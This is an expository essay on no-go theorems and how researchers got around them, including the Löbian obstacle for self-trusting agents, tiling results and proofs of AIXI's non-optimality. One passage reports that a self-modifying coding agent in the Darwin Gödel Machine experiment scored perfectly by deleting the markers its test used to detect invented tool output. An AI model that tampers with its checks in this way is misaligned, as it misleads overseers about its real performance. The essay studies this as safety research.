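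Researchers already knew that one more layer solves the two-input problem, but they lacked a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to several layers would lead nowhere, though they presented this only as an intuition. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained networks with several layers by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. They tested it on Minsky and Papert's problems and said that it answered the pair's pessimism. Others, including Paul Werbos in 1974, had already developed versions of the method for different reasons, so the theorems supplied good tests but not the solution.

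Many people blame *Perceptrons* for stopping research on neural networks for more than a decade. Minsky and Papert replied in a later edition that progress had already stalled because the field lacked adequate theory. These explanations are hard to separate because money and interest were also moving to other kinds of AI. But if the book did discourage work on networks with several layers, it did so through Minsky and Papert's unproved intuition about them, because the theorems didn't cover such networks.

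### When a no-go theorem is a go theorem

The five cases took between one year and 20:

| Theorem | What the way around dropped | Years to the way around | Did the theorem guide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1932 | Adding up individual results | 20 (Bohm) | No; the idea was older than the theorem |
| Arrow, 1951 | Ruling out comparisons between people | 19 (Sen) | Yes |
| Coleman and Mandula, 1967 | Using only ordinary Lie algebras | 4 (Golfand and Likhtman) | No |
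| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Having one layer of adjustable weights | 17 (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) | Partly; it supplied test problems |
| Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982 | Determinism, or unlimited delays | 1 (Ben-Or) | Yes |

In the cases where the theorem clearly guided the workaround, people couldn't easily abandon the goal. Engineers still had to make computers agree, and groups still had to make decisions. Physicists, however, could do without hidden variables, as Bell did for years. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a theorem about shutdown is more likely to redirect research if the people building AI agents consider shutdown indispensable.

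Dardashti draws a more general lesson, that no-go theorems are excellent tools for developing theories but, at first, unreliable grounds for stopping research. He thinks they are at first best read as "go theorems", or guides to what one might change. Researchers, in his view, too often overlook the option of changing the mathematical structure, as they did with Lie algebras. Experiments can support a physical assumption, but they rarely show that only one kind of mathematics could represent it. He also points to past theorems that researchers later got around. In 1981, for example, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that a certain kind of particle can't be simulated on a grid, and in 1992 David Kaplan avoided the problem by adding a dimension to the grid.

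Some negative results continue to rule out what they first seemed to rule out. Bell's theorem is an example, and a game can illustrate it. Alice and Bob are far apart, and each receives a question, 0 or 1, at random. They win if their answers match, except that when both receive question 1, their answers must differ. If they agree on all their answers beforehand, they can win in at most three of the four cases, or 75% of the time, because winning the other three cases requires all their answers to be the same, which loses the case where both receive 1. Using measurements on linked quantum particles, they can win about 85% of the time. Freeborn and colleagues note that physicists generally take Bell's theorem to rule out local hidden variables, unless the hidden facts are correlated with the experimenters' choices of what to measure.

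The theorem still led to further research. According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), physicists have spent the past two decades extending this style of reasoning to other questions, such as whether the quantum state is real and whether all observers share the same facts. Bell ended his 1982 paper by saying he suspected that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination", and he hoped that someone would find a way around the results about locality too.

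*Bell's go theorem* (Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa, 2026) takes up this hope by changing the mathematics. An advance plan answers all four questions, although no round of the game asks more than two. The paper replaces the plan with "records" that each cover only some of the questions, and builds models that win as often as quantum particles do without any influence between Alice and Bob. But ordinary probability no longer holds across combinations of questions that can't occur together. The models also allow any score from 75% to 100%, so they don't explain why the limit in nature is 85%, and nobody has yet extended them to the whole of quantum theory. An advance plan with ordinary probabilities still can't match the quantum score.

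The same is true of computers that must agree. Deterministic agreement with unlimited delays is still impossible, as it was in 1982, and engineers got something slightly weaker instead. Dardashti advises researchers to keep looking, but doesn't promise that they will find what they originally wanted.

People can also overuse von Neumann's example. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) cites it as a precedent for challenging the usual reading of Gödel's result that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Anybody who dislikes a theorem can make this comparison, but Hermann and Bell had good grounds for their challenge because they identified the particular assumption that failed, and Bell and Bohm showed what one could build without it.

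## The Löbian obstacle and trust in a successor

Gödel's result about consistency is a special case of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem, which takes only a few lines to derive, is also the source of the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Steinhardt disagreed about this obstacle in 2013.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory *T* has axioms and rules for deriving further statements. A proof in *T* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A computer can check such a list, and arithmetic can describe what a computer does, so a theory with enough arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Let □*P* be the claim that *T* proves *P*. The derivation needs three facts:

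- If *T* proves *P*, then *T* also proves □*P*, because *T* can verify the steps of the proof.
- *T* proves that □(*P* → *Q*) and □*P* together imply □*Q*.
- *T* proves that □*P* implies □□*P*.

The statement □*P* → *P* means that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. Anyone who trusts *T* believes this for every *P*. Löb's theorem is that *T* itself can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can prove *P*.

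To derive the theorem, suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Gödel's methods let us construct a self-referring statement Ψ that *T* proves equivalent to "if *T* proves Ψ, then *P*":

$$\Psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\Psi\to P)$$

1. *T* proves Ψ → (□Ψ → *P*), by construction.
2. Applying the first fact once and the second twice, *T* proves □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □*P*).
3. By the third fact, □Ψ implies □□Ψ, so *T* proves □Ψ → □*P*.
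4. We supposed that *T* proves □*P* → *P*, so *T* proves □Ψ → *P*.
5. But □Ψ → *P* is equivalent to Ψ. So *T* proves Ψ, and therefore also □Ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, *T* proves *P*.

If *P* is "0 = 1", then □*P* → *P* means that *T* is consistent, and we get Gödel's result. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) sums up the general case by saying that a proof system can prove its own proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove the statement.

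The same derivation also applies to standard logics of belief, which assume the three facts with □ read as "the agent believes" and add that the agent never believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that these logics become inconsistent once they allow sentences like Ψ. Most formal models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic of this kind or a similar logic of knowledge. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this inconsistency.

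### A program that rejects its own copy

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) illustrates the obstacle with a simple example. Somebody either offers a program some chocolate or shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. We want the program to accept the chocolate. We also want it to accept a broad range of successors, provided that every later successor will accept the chocolate too. The chocolate stands for any behaviour we want to preserve, such as the delivery robot never running out of power.

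We call a program good if it and every program in any chain of successors starting with it accept the chocolate. Program *A* always accepts the chocolate, and it accepts a successor *Y* exactly when *T* proves that *Y* is good. If we trust *T*, we can see that *A* is good, because it accepts only successors that *T* proves are good.

But *A* cannot accept an exact copy of itself. To do so, it would need a proof in *T* that *A* is good. Since *A* accepts any *Y* that *T* proves to be good, this proof would have to establish, for every *Y*,

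$$\Box\,\text{good}(Y)\to\text{good}(Y).$$

Now let *Y* be a program that refuses the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, *T* could prove this statement only if it could prove that *Y* is good. But *T* also proves that *Y* is not good, because *Y*'s refusal can be verified by running it, so *T* would be inconsistent. A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove that *A* is good, and *A* rejects its copy even though nothing is wrong with the copy.

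*A* could easily check a single decision by its copy by reading the proof behind it, but would have difficulty approving every decision the copy might make. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) therefore suggests letting the copy think but not act, so that it serves as a theorem-proving assistant to *A*. For a machine that rewrites itself, this might mean that it cannot rewrite some parts of its code.

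### Three generations

An agent can accept a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with added axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ be *T*₁ with similar axioms about *T*₁. Program *A*₂ relies on proofs in *T*₂, *A*₁ on proofs in *T*₁, and *A*₀ on proofs in *T*₀.

*A*₂ can accept *A*₁, because *T*₂ has an axiom that lets it infer "*Y* is good" from "*T*₁ proves that *Y* is good". Likewise, *A*₁ can accept *A*₀. But *A*₀ has no such axiom about *T*₀, so it cannot accept a copy of itself. It can still accept very simple programs, such as one that takes the chocolate and rejects every successor, but then the chain of successors ends.

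Adding more such axioms lets agents trust their successors for any fixed number of generations, as one of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested. But each generation can prove slightly less than its parent, which is odd for agents that are supposed to be improving.

### Chains that never end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains two ways to continue the chain forever. One uses an infinite descending family of theories. One such family starts from a numbered list of all possible proofs, where ψ(*n*) is the claim that proof number *n* does not derive a contradiction from the axioms of set theory. The theory *Uₙ* is arithmetic plus axioms stating that if ψ(*n*) holds, whatever *Uₙ*₊₁ proves is true. Anyone can check ψ(*n*) for a particular *n* by reading one proof. So an agent that uses *U*₁ can accept one that uses *U*₂, which can accept one that uses *U*₃, and so on without end.

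If set theory is consistent, so are these theories, but they all prove the false statement that set theory is inconsistent. Let *L* be the claim that every *Uₙ* proves that set theory is inconsistent. If arithmetic proves *L*, then each *Uₙ* proves that *Uₙ*₊₁ proves the inconsistency. *Uₙ* can then reason by cases. If ψ(*n*) holds, *Uₙ* trusts *Uₙ*₊₁ and draws the same conclusion. If ψ(*n*) fails, proof number *n* derives a contradiction in set theory. So if arithmetic proves *L*, then *L* is true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves *L*. In effect, the agents can trust an endless chain of successors only because they wrongly believe that the chain of trust ends somewhere.

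The other way is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. All the agents use the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. If κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude that the same statement is true of κ − 1. An agent acts only when it can prove that its action will not lead to disaster within κ steps.

Suppose an agent is considering a copy of itself that will take over after one safe step. The copy will act only if it can prove that its action is safe for κ steps. From this, the first agent can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step before the handover gives 1 + (κ − 1) = κ safe steps, which is what the first agent had to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore accept its copy, which can accept its own copy, and so on.

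This theory doesn't prove anything false, since its axioms hold whichever whole number κ stands for. But an agent shows only that weaker versions of its copy's conclusions are true. Someone outside can see that the argument works for every value of κ and conclude that there will never be a disaster, but the agents themselves can't.

Payor's solution to the chocolate problem redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that *T* proves to be good in this new sense. Suppose *A* accepts exactly the successors that *T* proves to be good in this sense. The definition then restates *A*'s rule, so proving that *A* is good is trivial, and *A* accepts its copy. *A* doesn't have to trust *T*'s proofs, but we do if we want to conclude that every later program will accept the chocolate.

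Payor admits that the solution is more than a decade old and brittle. For example, *A* still rejects a program that accepts *Y* after proving only that a proof of *Y*'s goodness exists. A reader of Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013) made a similar proposal and asked whether the successors' inability to ever improve their basic logic was too severe a drawback.

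### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust in a successor causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an endless series of agents, one for each step in time, want only for one of them to press a button eventually. Each agent can press it or leave it to the next. An agent that fully trusts its successor can reason that the next agent will either press the button or leave it only after proving that a later agent will press it. The first agent concludes that somebody will press it either way, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every later agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

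*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that agents who use probabilities can fail like this too. Its agents consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Let *bᵢ* be the probability the oracle gives that agent *i* or a later agent presses the button. Agent *i* must press if *bᵢ*₊₁ is less than 1. Otherwise, it may press or not.

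Suppose that *bᵢ* is less than 1 for some agent. Then *bᵢ*₊₁ is also less than 1, because it covers only some of the agents that *bᵢ* covers. So agent *i* must press, which makes *bᵢ* equal to 1, a contradiction. Every *bᵢ* must therefore be 1, but nothing requires any particular agent to press. The oracle can consistently predict that somebody will press the button even though no agent presses it. Ordinary probability theory would forbid this, since infinitely many zero chances add up to zero, but the oracle's predictions only have to be consistent from one step to the next.

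A commenter on the post compared the mistake to a proof by induction with no base case. In a finite series, the last agent would know that nobody comes after it, so it would press the button. Another remedy is to make the press worth less with each step of delay. If it loses 10% of its value per step, pressing now is worth 1 and leaving it is worth at most 0.9, so each agent prefers to press. Parametric polymorphism also helps. An agent that has to prove somebody will press within κ steps can't leave it to others, because κ might be 0.

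Some readers of the post found it hard to take the paradox seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail in them. The reply was that a person sees immediately that the button will stay unpressed unless somebody presses it, so the formal agents must lack some part of human reasoning that we would want an AI to have. Discounting the future also has a drawback, which one participant raised by asking whether a wonderful civilization that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

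### Trusting an agent you can't predict

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on what they call Vingean reflection, or reasoning about smarter versions of yourself. If an agent could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. It must therefore base its trust on general facts about how the successor decides. The usual expected utility framework doesn't reflect this restriction. Fallenstein and Soares considered proof-based agents the best available model of this kind of abstract reasoning.

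For the next nine years, the subject attracted little attention. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a list of posts about agents that approve successors like themselves, has only three entries between August 2015 and July 2024. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, then tried to revive the subject. *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) says that Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, four people worked with Demski on it in the spring of 2025, and weekly meetings continued afterwards.

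Demski has lost interest in the Löbian version of the problem. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski thinks results about expected utility can be strong enough without the suspicious-looking devices that logical agents need.

However, many agents that maximize expected utility don't trust their later selves, even when they can predict them perfectly. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

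$$\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(100)=45$$

dollars on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that looks only at its current prospects will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, avoids the conflict by choosing whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning how the coin landed.

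Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove that under certain conditions an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once in a fair world, meaning one where rewards depend on the agent's behaviour and not on the code that produces it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. Because the world is fair, the two policies are worth the same, so self-modification never gives the agent an advantage.

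Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already fixed all its future choices has no unpredictable successor to trust. They therefore turn to an earlier version of Dai's theory, which chooses one action at a time. This agent can settle for a smaller payoff than it could get. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, and then do so again after someone erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it gives probability *q* to choosing red the other time, its expected payoff is $10(1 − *q*) for green and $5*q* for red. When *q* is above 2/3 it chooses red, and it may do so both times. It would then gain by rewriting itself to choose green.

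Their main theorem assumes that such traps don't arise. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only that it will follow its decision rule, but each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also be able to tell how valuable its best combination of actions is without knowing which actions those are. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also allows an agent to modify itself when it is indifferent, so it does not rule out the removal of a safeguard that makes no difference to the agent's expected utility.

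An undated draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-like assumption. If the agent's error in judging that value is at most ε, then its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks to zero, but this does little to rule out irreversible mistakes. An agent that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps, a rate of 0.1%. The rate keeps falling, although the number of errors grows without limit. One version of the draft's result also commits the agent to trying every combination of its ordinary actions infinitely often, which would be unwise if any of them were dangerous.

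### Testing changes instead of proving them safe

Engineers have meanwhile built self-modifying agents that don't rely on proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that replaces the proof with tests. It uses a language model to edit its own code, tries each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of working versions to modify further. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the language model.

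Yudkowsky had argued against this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He thought average scores on test problems, as in an evolutionary algorithm, were not suitable evidence for changes that might fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that interprets the agent's goals. If a new version passes 1,000 tests, its failure rate might still be 0.3%, because a version that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Ruling out a failure rate above Fallenstein's one in 100 billion with the same confidence would take about 300 billion tests.

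A modified agent can also interfere with the test. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the agent from inventing output for tools it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented output. Requiring a proof that the change left those markers alone would have prevented this. But nobody knows how to prove that an edit will make a language model better at fixing software, so proofs could not have replaced the tests. Many mistakes can also be undone from the archive, as long as somebody notices them.

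Some self-modifying systems do require proofs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes one in which a language model or a person can propose a change with a proof that it meets a fixed standard. A small program called the gate checks the proof before the change takes effect. The example system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and changes may extend what it can do but must not alter the results of programs that already work. The gate accepts a change that lets people write (2 3 4) for 2 × 3 × 4, since (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects one that doubles every numerical result. The old programs keep working however many changes the gate accepts, a kind of assurance that the Darwin Gödel Machine lacks.

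People can also change the gate's standard, but only through another gate one level up, much as trust in *T*₁ rests on *T*₂. The system never has to prove that its own proof checker is trustworthy, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Amin leaves open which combinations of systems and gates are impossible, and hopes logicians will develop a "negative theory" of them.

### How the obstacle does on the four questions

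The theorem's assumptions fit trained networks badly, as the critics said, but they fit Amin's kind of system better. Its designers would face the obstacle if they wanted the system to replace its proof checker with an equally strong one, but only after proving that everything the new checker approves is true. They can avoid the obstacle by keeping the checker fixed.

The obstacle clearly guided some later research. Fallenstein, Payor and Demski each set out to change one of the assumptions behind it. But this was a small group, and many of its members had helped to pose the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave up proofs because it is impractical to prove, for most useful changes, that the change is beneficial, which would be true even without Löb's theorem.

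A fixed proof checker prevents a system from improving its basic logic. This seems a minor limitation, since existing checkers can already handle most of ordinary mathematics. Deciding what to prove and finding the proofs are much larger problems. The theorem therefore gives little support to the view that safe self-improvement is impossible.

None of these ways around the obstacle yet applies to the networks that companies train. Amin's gate protects a precisely defined property of an interpreter, and nobody has an equally precise definition of the goals in a network's weights. Demski thinks tiling theorems are still a long way from giving designers of real systems any advice that isn't already obvious.

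## The refutation of AIXI's optimality

The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that act on proofs. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent in this literature, uses probabilities instead, and many people who knew of it considered it the most intelligent agent possible. Most of the negative results about AIXI refute claims that it is optimal. Hutter himself helped prove several of these results.

### How AIXI chooses

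AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. We first fix a programming language (formally, a universal Turing machine). Each environment *e* that a program can simulate gets the weight 2^(−*K*(*e*)), where *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Solomonoff's predictor updates these weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. Switching to another language changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other, so the choice of language makes only a limited difference to the number of wrong predictions.

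Hutter added actions and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less, and the value of a policy is its weighted average reward, which also lies between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy π with the highest

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{e}2^{-K(e)}\,V_e(\pi),$$

where *Vₑ*(π) is the value of π in environment *e*. This is the delivery robot's calculation again, with every computable environment in place of an open and a shut bridge. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it explores whenever it expects the information to be worth more than it costs.

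Hutter proved or conjectured that AIXI is optimal in several senses:

- Pareto optimality: no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one.
- Maximal intelligence: Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as *V*(π), its average value over all computable environments. AIXI has the highest score by definition.
- Self-optimization: if some policy learns to act optimally throughout a class of environments, so does the version of AIXI that considers only that class.
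- Weak asymptotic optimality, which was only a conjecture: in every computable environment, the gap between AIXI's value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero on average over time.

### An agent that stops looking

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) refuted the conjecture. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people had assumed that Bayesian agents have a principled way to balance exploring against using what they know.

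*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) contains a small example. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second lever never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving one from the start, and ever smaller probabilities to later starts. A reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

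At the outset, trying the second lever is worthwhile. If the agent tries it once and goes back to the first lever when it fails, the expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103, so another attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455.$$

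This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second lever starts paying at step 150, the agent will forever earn half of what it could. Every decision was right according to its beliefs, but it fails to become optimal even on average.

Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no policy has a stronger property, strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap itself to shrink to zero and not just its average. An agent whose lapses become rarer but never stop could be weakly optimal but not strongly optimal. Suppose that in one world "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must at some point stop choosing "down" many times in a row. Now take a second world that is identical until that point, but where a long enough run of "down" afterwards leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The policy behaves the same way in both worlds, so it never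 gets that reward.

No computable policy can achieve even weak asymptotic optimality, because some computable world gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same trick. Incomputable policies can be weakly asymptotically optimal, but only if they discount the future in certain ways.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's result leaves open whether AIXI at least does well on ordinary tasks. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this depends on the programming language used to define AIXI's prior. Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior.

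Suppose the delivery robot always takes the ferry and earns 0.1 a step. Its prior gives 99% to a world in which taking any other route brings a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The remaining 1% goes to Solomonoff's usual mixture of all computable environments. As long as the robot takes the ferry, both parts of the prior predict the same observations. If each gives probability *p* to everything the robot has seen so far, the updated probability of hell is

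$$\frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p+0.01\,p}=0.99,$$

and it stays at 99% after a million crossings. Trying the bridge is worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the robot stays on the ferry. The bridge might actually pay 1 a step, ten times as much, but the robot will never find out. It would take the risk only if it came to expect less than 0.01 from the ferry.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy and any positive threshold, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above the threshold. The prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. It comes from a suitable choice of programming language, which need not look extreme by the usual measure, interpreter length. For a threshold of 0.01, an interpreter that runs ordinary programs in this language takes only seven extra bits.

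Such a change does little harm to a predictor. If the new mixture gives the ordinary one a weight of 1%, it gives every sequence at least 1% of the usual probability, so its total loss is at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits higher, however long the sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to trained predictors. The added loss from switching languages still depends only on the two languages, but it can be large because the bound includes the training error multiplied by 4 to the power of the languages' difference in bits. For a difference of seven bits, the factor is 16,384.

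AIXI has no such protection because an agent sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI does learn to predict the value of its own policy correctly. In the example, the robot is right that the ferry yields 0.1.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even at simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI will then get only a third right, while somebody tossing a coin would get half. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because a hell that comes later doesn't affect its choices.

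Probably no ordinary programming language makes this particular hell so likely, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the languages that do unnatural. But they could not say what a natural language is. One could require short interpreters to and from some reference language, but would then have to choose that language. Markus Müller tried to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Even a natural language would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal, because Orseau's result applies to any fixed prior.

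### Scores that depend on the language

The same construction undermines the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. For any version of AIXI, we can choose a prior that gives 99.9% probability to a world where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Measured with this prior, AIXI's intelligence is at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. In a suitable language, even a policy of doing nothing can come as close as we like to the top score. AIXI has the highest possible score only if we measure it in the language that defines it.

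Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the language, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it, which makes it worthless here. A policy A is Pareto optimal if no policy B does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one. Any such B would have to act differently from A at some point in that environment. We could then write a short program for a world that reproduces the history up to that point, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better than B in this world, so no such B exists. The argument works for any A, including the policy of a robot that never leaves the depot.

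The self-optimization theorem still holds, but it does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy can learn to act optimally in all of them. It is useful for narrower classes, such as environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. In these, the Bayesian agent becomes optimal if it looks further and further ahead. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality property that was both non-trivial and independent of the language.

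### Agents that explore more

The trouble comes from too little exploration, so the obvious remedy is to add more. Lattimore and Hutter had already done so in 2011, with a weakly optimal agent that resembles AIXI but sometimes explores even when it doesn't expect this to increase its reward. A later remedy uses Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. The agent picks one environment at random according to the probabilities it currently assigns, acts for a while as though that environment were the real one, and then picks again. According to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), the expected gap between the value the agent achieves and the best available value shrinks to zero. If every mistake is recoverable, the agent's total loss compared with acting optimally from the beginning also grows more slowly than the number of steps.

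Suppose the robot with the dogmatic prior uses Thompson sampling and, for simplicity, assigns its other 1% to a single world where the bridge gives a reward of 1. In each period it has a 1% chance of picking that world and trying the bridge, so the chance that it still hasn't tried after 500 periods is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A single positive reward from the bridge then rules out hell. But if hell is real, the robot has about a 99.3% chance of entering it within those 500 periods.

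BayesExp, another repaired agent, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that it lowers over time. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It achieves strong asymptotic optimality in every computable environment if there is a fixed limit to how far ahead it looks. Leike and Hutter's table of optimality notions had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem.

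Lattimore and Hutter's proof is sound, but they defined a policy as a rule that gives one action for each history, so the proof doesn't apply to Inq, which uses randomness to choose its actions. The proof needs a point after which the policy certainly never makes another long run of "down", and a random policy may have no such point. For example, an agent that explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t* explores less and less often but never stops for good, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The result depends on the definition of a policy, much as Coleman and Mandula's theorem depends on their choice of Lie algebras.

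Cohen and colleagues point out that random exploration on such a simple schedule isn't enough in general. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the agent tries it with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, there is about a 29% chance that the agent never tries the door. Inq therefore has to estimate how much it would learn from exploring.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, take a simpler approach. Their agent predicts the future reward from each action directly, without a model of the world. It usually picks the action with the best prediction, but acts at random at a small constant rate. They prove that its gap from the optimum eventually stays below any chosen limit, assuming that its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. No policy without randomness can do this for limits below 1/4. If each step counts for 90% as much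 as the one before and the limit is 0.1, the agent can act at random at most once in 1,000 steps. The limit can't be zero because the agent never stops acting at random.

### Exploring into disaster

All these repairs make the agent try things it has good reason to avoid. Leike and Hutter had already noted that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues made this concern into a theorem. If there is no way to get close to the maximum reward forever, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. Roughly, an event is accessible if opportunities to cause it keep coming back. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.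 They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

The central step is that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off the bridge five times and would never do so again. Some computable world has matched the real one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth jump. Nothing the agent has seen rules this world out, and it would fall permanently short of the optimum there. An agent with a guarantee for every computable world therefore has to jump a sixth time, then a seventh, and so on. If each attempt at an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

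The optimality theorems still hold, because they compare the agent only with the best it can do from its current situation. An agent in hell gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, so it already does as well as it can. Lattimore and Hutter had mentioned this in 2011 as an apparently unavoidable feature of learning when some mistakes are permanent.

A sensible agent arguably wouldn't take the sixth-jump world seriously, just as we don't keep jumping off bridges to check whether the laws of physics have changed. But an agent that dismisses such worlds, as AIXI does, is relying on its prior and gives up the guarantee for all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues say that, given their theorem, AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable. Their theorem changes the significance of Orseau's result. Orseau showed that AIXI fails a test of optimality, and ten years later they showed that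 any agent passing the test would probably destroy itself in a dangerous world.

Cohen and colleagues offer an agent, Mentee, with a more modest guarantee. Mentee never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a mentor, who could be a person, choose the action. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple test environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is useful only if we can trust the mentor to explore safely, and it doesn't ensure that Mentee will find anything much better than what the mentor does.

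### Training away a bad prior

Another reply to the dogmatic prior is that nobody would deploy an agent without training it first. The operators could override the robot's controls and force it to take the bridge. As soon as it earned a reward there, the probability of hell would fall from 99% to zero.

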